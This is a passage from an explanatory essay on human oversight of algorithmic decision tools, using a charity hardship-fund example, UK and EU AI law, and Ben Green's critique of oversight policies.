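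The draft guidance sets no minimum time, so Owen's ten seconds do not by themselves show that his involvement wasn't real. If he had already spent an hour with the applicant and formed his own view, he could have made a real decision and still clicked quickly. Here he knows nothing about the applicant except the tool's recommendation. The charity's log would be the same in both cases unless it also recorded what he had considered.

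Priya's case is easier to decide because she can't change anything, but it is harder to detect because an inspector would see her reading carefully and perhaps taking notes. Letting her pass doubtful cases to her manager would help only with the applications the manager reviews. Everyone else would still get an automated decision.

The reason Priya can't depart from the result matters. If the council has set a rule that nobody with savings above £1,000 can get a grant, and the software only compares an applicant's savings with that limit, the ICO might not treat the result as the system's decision. The ICO gives the example of a shop that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. A score based on an applicant's past behaviour is different, because the software is assessing the person.

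The charity can lawfully let Owen or Priya work this way if no sensitive data is involved and it gives applicants the safeguards in Article 22C. It breaks the law if it calls the tool "decision support" and provides none of those safeguards. These duties fall on the charity, not the advisers, which makes it harder to use Owen as a moral crumple zone, at least under data protection law.

Marta's decisions pass the test, but a wrong recommendation may still mislead her, as wrong suggestions misled the caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study. Her training should help, though the law doesn't require the charity to check that it does. Her applicants also lose the right under Article 22C to contest a refusal, while Owen's and Priya's keep it. The charity could avoid this odd result by offering everyone an appeal.

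In an EU country, the provider could meet Article 14 in all three cases, because all the advisers use the same software, with the same button for overruling it. The charity would breach Article 26 in Priya's case, because she has no authority. Owen's case would depend on why he was so quick. If the charity allows ten seconds for each application, it is probably not giving him the support he needs. If he has twenty minutes and spends them on his phone, the charity may have met its duty to choose and equip him properly, even though nobody is overseeing the tool.

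### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse because a promise of human oversight legitimises flawed or controversial tools that officials might otherwise have to abandon. Agencies and their suppliers can then avoid responsibility for the harm these tools cause.

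Suppose local people object that the hardship-fund tool gives low scores to anyone who has recently moved house. The council might reply that the score is only advice and that an adviser makes every decision. That sounds reassuring, but it draws attention away from whether the council should score people this way at all, and it is misleading if the adviser is Owen.

Green would replace reliance on the individual reviewer with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify including it in the decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process. For the hardship fund, the council might have to test whether advisers catch known errors in the tool's recommendations. If advisers missed the errors, the council could not count their approval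 as a safeguard.

Defenders of oversight can reply that people sometimes do the job well, as the law students in the court experiment did. This counters the claim that human review never works, but it doesn't refute Green's proposal, because the students' results are the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce.

A more damaging reply is that the rules may change, or the supplier may update the model, after an agency has tested a tool. An applicant may also have circumstances that the test didn't cover. A person who reads the application can sometimes catch these problems when an earlier vote or evaluation could not. This supports having both kinds of oversight, which Green's proposal allows, since the agency can still use human reviewers if it shows that they help.

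The most practical objection is cost. A small charity can't afford an experiment and a public consultation for every tool, and applicants may wait longer for money if it tries. The full process would make more sense for a tool that a national agency uses to stop payments than for one that drafts appointment reminders. Several councils with the same tool could also share one test if their staff and workloads were similar.

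Existing law includes small parts of Green's proposal. DLA Piper notes that Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess the effects on people's rights before they use a high-risk system, and to describe how human oversight will work. UK central government must publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, and the register listed more than 100 tools by November 2025, according to the ICO's impact assessment. But deployers can describe oversight without showing that it works, and a register entry gives the public no say in whether a tool goes ahead. A council that wants evidence that oversight works could require a test with its own staff in the purchase contract.
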